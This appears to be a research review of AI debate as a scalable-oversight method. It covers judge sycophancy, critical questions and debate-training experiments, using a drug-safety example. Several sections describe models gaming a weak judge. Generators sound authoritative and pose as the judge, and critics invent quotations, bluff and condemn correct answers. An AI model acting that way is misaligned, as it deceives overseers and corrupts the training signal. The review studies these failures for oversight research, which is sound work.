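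Judges were also more likely to change a verdict when a user challenged it directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time when it saw a one-sided argument on its own, and 55% of the time when the same argument came as a reply to the verdict it had just given. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Debate has an advantage here because, as they note, two opposing advocates leave no single user to agree with. Sycophancy is another possible explanation for some of LoFa's results, since a user kept pressing the fallacious arguments on its models.

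It is harder to establish whether the model judges preferred the *better* arguments. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed in only 100 of them, barely more than chance, on which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. Like the model judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, though the model judges consistently rated it the least persuasive.

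There is some evidence that content mattered. Suttle and Lillis found that an advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same advocate without the summary in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. GPT-4o gained the most, winning 56% to 68% of the time, as we would expect if weaker advocates were losing because they lacked good points. But the four Qwen judges favoured the side that made more arguments, while the Gemini 3 Pro judges favoured the side that made fewer, so the two groups can hardly both have been following the quality of the case.

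Agreement between people and models looks better with more human raters. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people on 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 annotators. Averaging that many ratings gives a much less noisy result than relying on two law graduates. The larger models generally ranked the speeches much as the annotators did but gave lower scores. The strongest Qwen model rated speeches by human debaters about as highly as people did, but rated those written by GPT-2, an old language model, almost two points lower on a five-point scale.

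People and models rated the quality of opening speeches, which depends on style and structure as well as reasoning. Sternlicht and colleagues also found that all five model judges they tested rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. They had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, so nobody knows whether people would have agreed. Neither experiment compared a fallacy with its matched valid argument, so a judge could do well in both and still treat the careful and careless versions of the Lind argument alike.

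### Making models ask critical questions

Critical questions are an obvious remedy for model judges too, but a model would have to ask useful ones and recognise a good answer.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, tested the first of these skills. They collected 220 passages of real argument, mostly from political and online debates, and had fact-checkers and journalists sort nearly 5,000 questions about them by usefulness. A question was useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments. Eleven models wrote three questions for each passage in a test set. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 57% useful questions. This is probably a slight underestimate, because the automatic scoring rejected any question that didn't match one already in the dataset.

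Many of the questions were formulaic, and about half of those from the Qwen models followed two templates, such as asking what evidence a speaker gives for a claim. In the halvetine debate, "What evidence supports this?" would normally be a fair question. If Pro had already cited trials, it would be a poor one, because the answer wouldn't show whether anyone had tested the patients' livers. The models were even worse at recognising useful questions. When they labelled questions directly, their agreement with the human labels was at most 0.1, where 0 is chance. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may ask much better questions.

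The largest measured gains come from Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*. Their method has a model write a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning and a statement of its goal. The model turns each of these into a question, and the final prompt includes all three, ranked by how confident the model was when it used each one. For GPT-4, the share of texts labelled with the correct fallacy changed as follows:

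| Texts | Plain prompt | "Think step by step" | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News propaganda | 32% | 31% | 40% |
| Argotario dialogues | 60% | 56% | 84% |
| Educational examples | 40% | 41% | 49% |
| Covid-19 posts and news | 36% | 43% | 86% |
| Climate news | 18% | 17% | 78% |

The questions helped on every set, whereas a general instruction to think step by step hardly helped. The Covid-19 result is weaker than it looks because every accuracy reported for that set is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests the test had only 14 items. The climate set is larger, but it isn't clear why the same method should add 60 points there and only 8 or 9 on propaganda and educational examples.

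These questions aren't Walton's, and they don't depend on the argument's scheme. Questions based on the explanation worked best and those based on the counterargument worst, which is a little discouraging for debate because debates produce many counterarguments. A more serious limitation is that Jeong and colleagues measured how often the model named the right fallacy. As the matched arguments showed, a classifier can improve on this measure by recognising schemes more reliably, which can also lead it to flag more sound arguments as fallacies.

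Shen and colleagues found a comparable benefit for resistance. When they told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its resistance to most fallacies rose by 7 to 13 points on the questions in the table above, but its resistance to appeals to authority fell by about 2 points. They suspect that GPT-4 defers to authority and that reasoning doesn't correct this. A simpler explanation is that reasoning alone can't reveal that an expert doesn't exist, so the model would have to look the expert up or hear from an opponent who had.

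None of these experiments measured whether critical questions help a model accept good uses of a scheme as well as reject bad ones. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence have since built a system based on answering such questions, but according to Singh and colleagues it needs specially annotated data and two models. Singh and colleagues have released their matched arguments with the critical question for each, so a simpler test is now possible. A researcher could show a model each argument with its question, as the human annotators saw them, and count how many fallacies it catches and how many reasonable arguments it wrongly flags.

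Even good questions may not separate strong positions from weak ones if models can answer any question. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had nine models decide 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. For each decision, a judge model identified the scheme of the argument and asked the deciding model that scheme's critical questions. Two judge models then scored whether the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient. About 82% of the defences met the minimum on every criterion, and nearly all the answers were at least relevant.

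The models were defending their own decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would defend a falsehood. But it suggests that a fluent answer to a critical question is only weak evidence of a good argument. If a capable Pro is asked what Lind's opinion rests on, it will probably give an answer that sounds sufficient, and the judge will still have to find out whether that answer is true.

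Defences failed mostly because the model hedged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short in 55% of its defences and GPT-5.4 in only 1%. Low-scoring defences were no shorter than good ones but used more words such as "might" and "could", and very few contradicted themselves. As Henselmans and colleagues point out, their scoring doesn't show whether a model was right to narrow its claim. If Con asks whether Lind's expertise covers the heart, an honest Pro should admit that it doesn't and claim only that halvetine is safe for the liver, but a judge that scored answers this way might mark Pro down for it.

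## Whether debate leads judges to the right answer

Because debate training rewards whichever side wins, most experiments on AI debate measure how often the judge ends up with the right answer.

### The usual experiment

Experimenters choose questions whose answers they already know and offer the judge two options, one right and one wrong, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. One debater argues for each option. The judge also needs a handicap, because a judge who could work out the answer alone wouldn't need debaters. Some experimenters hide a document from the judge, some recruit people who don't know the subject, and some use a judge model that is weaker than the debaters.

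They then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with a baseline, either the judge answering alone or consultancy, in which the AI usually has to defend the wrong answer in half of the cases. A judge who believed every consultant would score only 50%, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Beating the unaided judge is therefore stronger evidence for debate than beating consultancy.

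As with the detective stories, a correct verdict doesn't show that the judge weighed the arguments correctly. A judge who rightly rules for Pro may have done so only because of Dr Lind's title.

Judges sometimes reach the right verdict by luck. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a language model to review judges' explanations for signs that the judge had done its own checking. When the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, correctly rejected a wrong answer, the reviewing model labeled 30% to 75% of those verdicts lucky, depending on the format. No person checked the labels, so these figures are rough.

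Debaters can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. According to *When does debate help a weak judge*, models in trial debates about mathematics often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems only a few months old. The researchers dropped final-answer mathematics because a judge could have scored well on it by approving nonsensical arguments.

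### Early results, 2022 to 2024

Most of the early experiments, which Kenton and colleagues summarise, used QuALITY, a reading test with long articles. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 took their place. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models helped both human and model judges who couldn't see the article.

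Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using only models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When only the debaters could read an article, debate also beat a judge answering alone, but not a judge who had the article. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone.

Unlike Pro and Con, the debaters in the article tasks could quote the article, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the judge evidence. These experiments showed little sign that debate helped judges weigh evidence they could already see.

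Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the AI had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and only slightly worse at accepting a right one.

### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

The early experiments paid little attention to what judges already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people hold strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and cited scientific sources, and the judges could question it. Accuracy changed as follows:

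| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points of accuracy from debate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a gap that was not significant. This contrast arises because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

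A consultant arguing alone strongly influenced judges. Combining the published results for both groups, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the true answer and 37% when it defended the false one. Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231, compared with 0.335 for consultancy. Lower is better, and always claiming to be 50% sure would score 0.25.

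The experiment is a milder test of prior beliefs than it seems. The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so general scepticism about COVID-19 did little to mislead people about these particular claims.

Rahman and colleagues also tested models as judges. Models told to imitate people like the participants were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for models without a persona. The model judges also assessed climate claims, which the human judges were not given.

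### People improved with debate, and model judges were mixed

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, tests beliefs that are more closely tied to the question. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific claims, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific claims for three rounds, and participants chose again. The study had 507 participants across five experiments.

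In the main debate experiment, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less with debate, from 58 to 68.

More than half of the debate group started with the wrong answer, so the group might have improved somewhat even if people had changed their answers at random. In that case, we would expect 13 or 14 of the 23 who switched to move to the right answer. The actual number was 19, so debate probably helped.

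The size of the gain is less certain. In two other experiments, another 232 people judged the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose by 11 points in one experiment and 4 in the other. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about 10 points is a better estimate of the gain than 16.

In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with the true one. Neither change was significant on its own. The first group had more room to improve, and was still wrong more than half the time after the debate.

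Lying was probably harder because the researchers required each debater to argue from its side's general belief, a rule meant to stop the two from converging on the same position. The debater defending the false claim about American policy therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed, and its opponent could refute this by mentioning Concorde. Without the rule, the lying debater would have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the government did about it.

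The researchers gave the same debates to eight language models:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed significance, though the model got significantly worse after consultancy, dropping from 84.4% to 76.6%.

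The larger models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so debate could add little. To leave room for improvement, the researchers also instructed models to hold the false general belief. Debate then moved GPT-5.2 further from the truth, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that didn't move may have been unpersuaded or may just have been playing its assigned role.

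### Panels of judges

Several judges might do better than one, since their individual mistakes could cancel out. To test this on people, the researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65.3%, a difference of two groups.

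Most of that improvement comes from the debate itself, and voting adds only a little. If three independent judges are each right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3$$

With $p$ at 0.586, the rate for all 324 people, the formula gives 0.63, almost exactly what the groups achieved. When members are usually wrong, the same formula gives a panel lower accuracy than a single member. At $p=0.44$ it gives 0.41, and groups in which most members began with the false general belief were right 41.7% of the time.

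Discussing the debate didn't make people more accurate. After 127 people talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Hahn and Hornikx's objection to treating group deliberation as a sign of reliability seems to apply here.

For model judges, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. Seven judges were no more accurate than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where most members had been given the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. In panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges differed in both their underlying models and their assigned personas, so either difference could be the reason.

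### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested debates between a proposer and a critic, neither of them assigned to lie, on programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles. The critic could agree with the proposer's answer, and the weaker judge could see the whole problem. The researchers compared this with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

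The study scored judges by averaging how well they identified right answers and how well they identified wrong ones, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. The table also shows how often a judge's correct verdicts in debate involved its own checking, and roughly what share of wrong answers it accepted. This share is the study's error rates divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

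| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy | Correct verdicts with checking | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 points | 98% | 61% → 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 points | 91% | 49% → 22% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 points | 100% | 70% → 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 points | 31% | 42% → 42% |
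| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points | 53% | 38% → 43% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and had no clear effect on the other two. In the first three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the last two. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from general ability.

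In one programming debate, a program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to $s$, and to reject impossible requests. It rejected any $s$ below $n$, but it should have rejected any $s$ below $2n-1$, the smallest possible total. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked out the minimum again, tried an impossible request with three nodes and rejected the program.

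In the other debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when $n$ was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for that case, and it dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

Judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. This mistake made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of five pairs and four formats. The researchers consider it worse for training than rejecting a right answer, because it rewards bad work, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Debate made the mistake less common for three pairs, but even then Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong answers it saw.

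The critics, too, missed real flaws more often than they invented false ones. Invented flaws were rare in the puzzles but appeared in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, usually because the critic had traced the code incorrectly. A judge that can't run the program may find such a trace convincing.

Later speeches made almost no difference. For the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when it saw only the answer and the critic's first message. This is probably because of the tasks. Once a critic has named an input that breaks a program, the judge can try it without hearing from anyone else. But if Con asks what Lind's opinion rests on, the judge can find out only from Pro's reply.

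### Why the results differ

Debate helps most when the debaters can tell the judge something new. That explains why it worked when judges couldn't see the article, and perhaps why people gained from the 2026 debates about unfamiliar technology while models that already knew the facts mostly didn't. The programming judges benefited even though nothing was hidden from them, because the critic noticed a flaw they had missed.

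A difference in ability between judge and debaters matters for the same reason. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model used for the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Accuracy after debate stayed about the same, but the stronger judge did better in consultancy. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points, again because it did better in consultancy. Part of the original advantage therefore came from instructions that made the judge less accurate when there was no critic.

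The judge must also be able to follow the critic. On tasks without a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues sometimes found a benefit, but only for judges that were weaker than the debaters without being too weak. People in the October 2026 study knew far less about the subjects than Claude Opus 4.5 and still improved, perhaps because short factual claims are easier to follow than a program.

Prior beliefs affect the results mainly by changing judges' starting accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the two groups started with equal accuracy and gained equally. In the October 2026 study, people with the false belief started at 20% and gained more, while several models started near 90% and could hardly gain. A large improvement may therefore depend as much on the choice of questions as on debate.

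The debaters' own beliefs may matter too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. The debaters won more often when defending the view they had favoured beforehand, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder. Yet when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same debater, it rated those *against* the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

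The order of speeches can outweigh all of this. In one version of the experiment, the debaters took turns, so the second could answer the first within each round and always spoke last. The judge favoured the second speaker in every match-up but one. The questions had no agreed answers, so it isn't known how much this would have reduced accuracy.

Many experimenters avoid this advantage by having both debaters write each round at the same time and then showing the speeches in both orders. Even so, the three smallest judges in the October 2026 study strongly favoured whichever argument they read first. Llama 3.1 was right 74.4% of the time on its own, 83.3% when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. Averaging the two orders gives a fair score for an experiment, but a judge like Llama that read each debate only once would often favour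 a debater just for appearing first.

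## Training debaters to win a judge's verdict

In most of the experiments described so far, the judge's verdicts didn't affect how the debaters argued, but in training, each verdict changes how they argue next time. A judge who errs at random mostly adds noise, because the better answer still wins more often. But if the judge keeps making the same error, training rewards whichever debater benefits from it, and the debaters learn to provoke it.

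### How a small bias grows

Suppose Pro trains on thousands of debates about different drugs. Describing the trials wins 60% of the time, but citing an expert wins 70% because the judge is too impressed by experts. Under a simple learning rule, each round of training multiplies the odds that Pro cites an expert by the ratio of these win rates, 0.7/0.6. If Pro starts by citing an expert in 10% of debates, it will do so in 71% after 20 rounds and 98% after 40, even if the experts know nothing about the drugs.

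Now suppose that Con learns to ask what the expert's opinion rests on. Whether this helps depends on the judge:

| Situation | Pro's win rate with a careful expert | Pro's win rate with a careless expert | What Pro learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con doesn't ask | 70% | 70% | To cite any expert |
| Con asks, and the judge considers the answer | 70% | 30% | To cite careful experts |
| Con asks, and the judge distrusts anyone Con questions | 30% | 30% | To describe the trials instead |

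Con's question corrects the bias only if the judge considers the answer. A judge who distrusts every expert Con questions is biased the other way, so Con learns to question every expert, including the Dr Lind who led a careful review.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment on whether a critic can protect a judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned two roles, and each debate had three steps:

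1. The generator solves a competition mathematics problem and gives a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.

The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's is $1-r$. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The debaters were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems the researchers had set aside for testing. The generator began slightly below that level and soon passed it. In debate training, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

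They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{R_a W_r-R_r W_a}{\sqrt{(R_a+R_r)(W_a+W_r)(R_a+W_a)(R_r+W_r)}}$$

$R_a$ and $R_r$ are the numbers of right answers the judge accepted and rejected, and $W_a$ and $W_r$ are the same counts for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

MCC can reveal a failure that accuracy hides. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones is correct 80% of the time and has an MCC of 0.40. If the judge starts accepting nearly everything, say 74 right answers and 24 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 75%, but its MCC falls to 0.08.

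The generator's accuracy on the test problems depended on where its reward came from:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell, which is reward hacking. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only peak and the peak with true answers, but that is only two percentage points. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

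The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Both changes could slow reward hacking as well as learning, so they may account for some of the stability. The researchers also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point gain by treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

### What the debaters learned

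Without a critic, the generator learned to sound authoritative, to rely on unjustified shortcuts and to write remarks as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds nine letters to it, in order, during the day. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The judge repeated the generator's steps, including the assumption, and accepted 128.

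Tricks of this kind seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the reward was based on the true answers, the generator earned much more on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when the reward came from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater trained on debates about drugs, with a judge who overvalues credentials, would learn a habit that also works in debates about bridges.

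The critic made the generator's tricks less effective. In one debate, the generator found the minimum of an expression by using a value that no positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In another, the critic alleged a contradiction in a correct solution to a logarithm problem, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

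The researchers had told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did so later, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. By the end, it behaved just like a critic told to attack. More encouragingly, generators told to give convincing wrong answers also stopped following their instructions and learned to solve the problems properly, apparently because this was the easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that has been told to mislead may stop more easily than one that has learned to.

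When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to bluff, including by inventing quotations from the solution, and often succeeded. Letting the generator reply raised the judge's accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. The replies were also emphatic and accusatory, so the extra round improved the verdicts without making the debaters more honest.

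The researchers also trained a critic with the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but that was not enough to make it persuasive. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

### Word limits and what they cost

The debate results depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured long critiques, so training pushed the critic to write them. The critic also has a natural advantage, because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack.

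The researchers therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and deducted reward for going over. All three worked, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The limits applied only to what the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

A word limit can also keep out a good objection, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers regard this as a real drawback, and it could be greater in the halvetine debate. Con can say "That's just an appeal to authority" within any limit, but may need several paragraphs to explain why regular blood tests could have missed a particular kind of liver damage. A tight limit might therefore favour labelling an argument over answering it.

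In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Only the generator's first answer is ultimately used, so a dishonest critic is acceptable if it improves that answer. This is reasonable as long as the judge can recognise false objections. If it can't, the generator learns to avoid whatever attracts those objections, which may include sound arguments that look like fallacies. The team also concedes that the critic's tricks don't inspire confidence.

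### When critics exploited the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. With a weak judge, their generator became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained on true answers. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

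The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, even correct ones. When a longer format gave it a second turn, it learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it at the end. A stronger judge also became less reliable, but more slowly.

The generator was able to improve while the judge got worse because even an inaccurate judge can reward right answers more than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns four times as much reward as a wrong one on average. The generator stops learning only when the judge's verdict no longer depends on whether the answer is right.

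The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash version | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier, with less room for improvement |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
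| Who speaks last | Critic, in the main experiment | Critic |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer | Fell during training |

Wells and colleagues blame the design of their game, in which the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution and also has the last word. These features can't be the whole explanation, because the main DeepMind experiment had both and its judge stayed reliable. The DeepMind researchers point instead to Wells and colleagues' easier problems, which they think led the team to restrict how long its models could reason. The word limits probably matter too, since DeepMind's own critic came to dominate without them. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, and Wells and colleagues report their main results from a single random seed.

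They suggest penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether changes like these would produce a sound game or only expose subtler problems.

It is also unclear how much the critic needs to train. The DeepMind researchers found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* found nearly the opposite. Instead of training a model, the researchers sampled many solutions and favoured those the judge rated highest, which made solutions to programming problems more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from training the critic, because the main tests used only 28 questions and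 the method can't detect tricks that a model learns on one question and reuses on others.

### Systematic human error

These judges were language models, but people have consistent biases too. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is largely human because developers rely on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system. The paper lists five weaknesses in that judgement: bias and sensitivity to context, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the inability to check work beyond one's expertise.

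Their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, mentions some well-studied examples: an irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, and people often stop looking once they find an option that seems good enough. A judge in the halvetine debate who stops at the first acceptable reason would teach Pro to open with its most impressive expert.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, point out that the mistakes left after optimising for human approval tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If reviewers notice nine out of ten kinds of error, training removes those nine and leaves the tenth, so the work looks almost flawless to them.

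One reply is that a debate doesn't need a perfect judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. The critic may therefore overwrite the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the other debater can win only with an argument that would still hold under any errors of that size.

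Suppose a conclusion about halvetine needs a simple majority of 100 human judgements, and 70 support it. If the critic may reverse any five, at least 65 still support the conclusion, so it stands. This rule, like prover-estimator debate, favours stable arguments over long chains.

It is hard to decide which questions to count. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards that 1%. A reader of the post raised the opposite worry that, if the fraction covers all possible questions, those relevant to halvetine are such a tiny part that the critic could overwrite the answers to all of them. Estimating the error rate is also hard. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could check some of the answers, or that developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stopped being useful and then lower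 it a little.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also relies on conclusions that survive a few wrong answers, and suggests getting them by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority. These methods would help with errors that depend on wording or on the individual, but not if nearly everyone overvalues experts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that, for problems that break down into stable parts, no protocol that only puts questions to human judges can outperform its own. Doing better on those problems would require something more, such as knowledge of where people go wrong.

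So the reply works when errors are scattered, and also when they are concentrated, if the conclusion has enough independent support. It doesn't work when the conclusion depends mainly on the kind of argument people misjudge.

### From mathematics to presumptive arguments

Debate training has succeeded most clearly in mathematics, where a judge can often confirm an objection by calculation and a single error can invalidate a solution. An objection to a presumptive argument usually does less damage. If Con shows that Lind read only a summary, Pro loses one reason for calling halvetine safe, and the judge still has to weigh the rest.

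The DeepMind judge also had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, partly because the generator might cite theorems that don't exist. This rule excluded most appeals to authority. It does little harm in mathematics, where the generator can supply the proof, but it would be unworkable in the halvetine debate because Pro can't rerun a five-year trial in the transcript. A judge with the same rule would have to ignore both Lind and the trials.

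Honesty may also be a less successful strategy outside mathematics. The generators told to mislead apparently gave up because solving the problem was easier than fooling the judge. With halvetine, a debater might need years of research to find the truth but only minutes to find a sympathetic expert. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate does not yet have a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error, such as ten trials that all failed to test the liver.

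Some evidence comes from outside mathematics. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about long articles. Judges became four percentage points more accurate, and training a lone consultant brought no such gain. But those questions can be answered from the articles, and we have nothing comparable for deciding whether Lind deserves to be believed.

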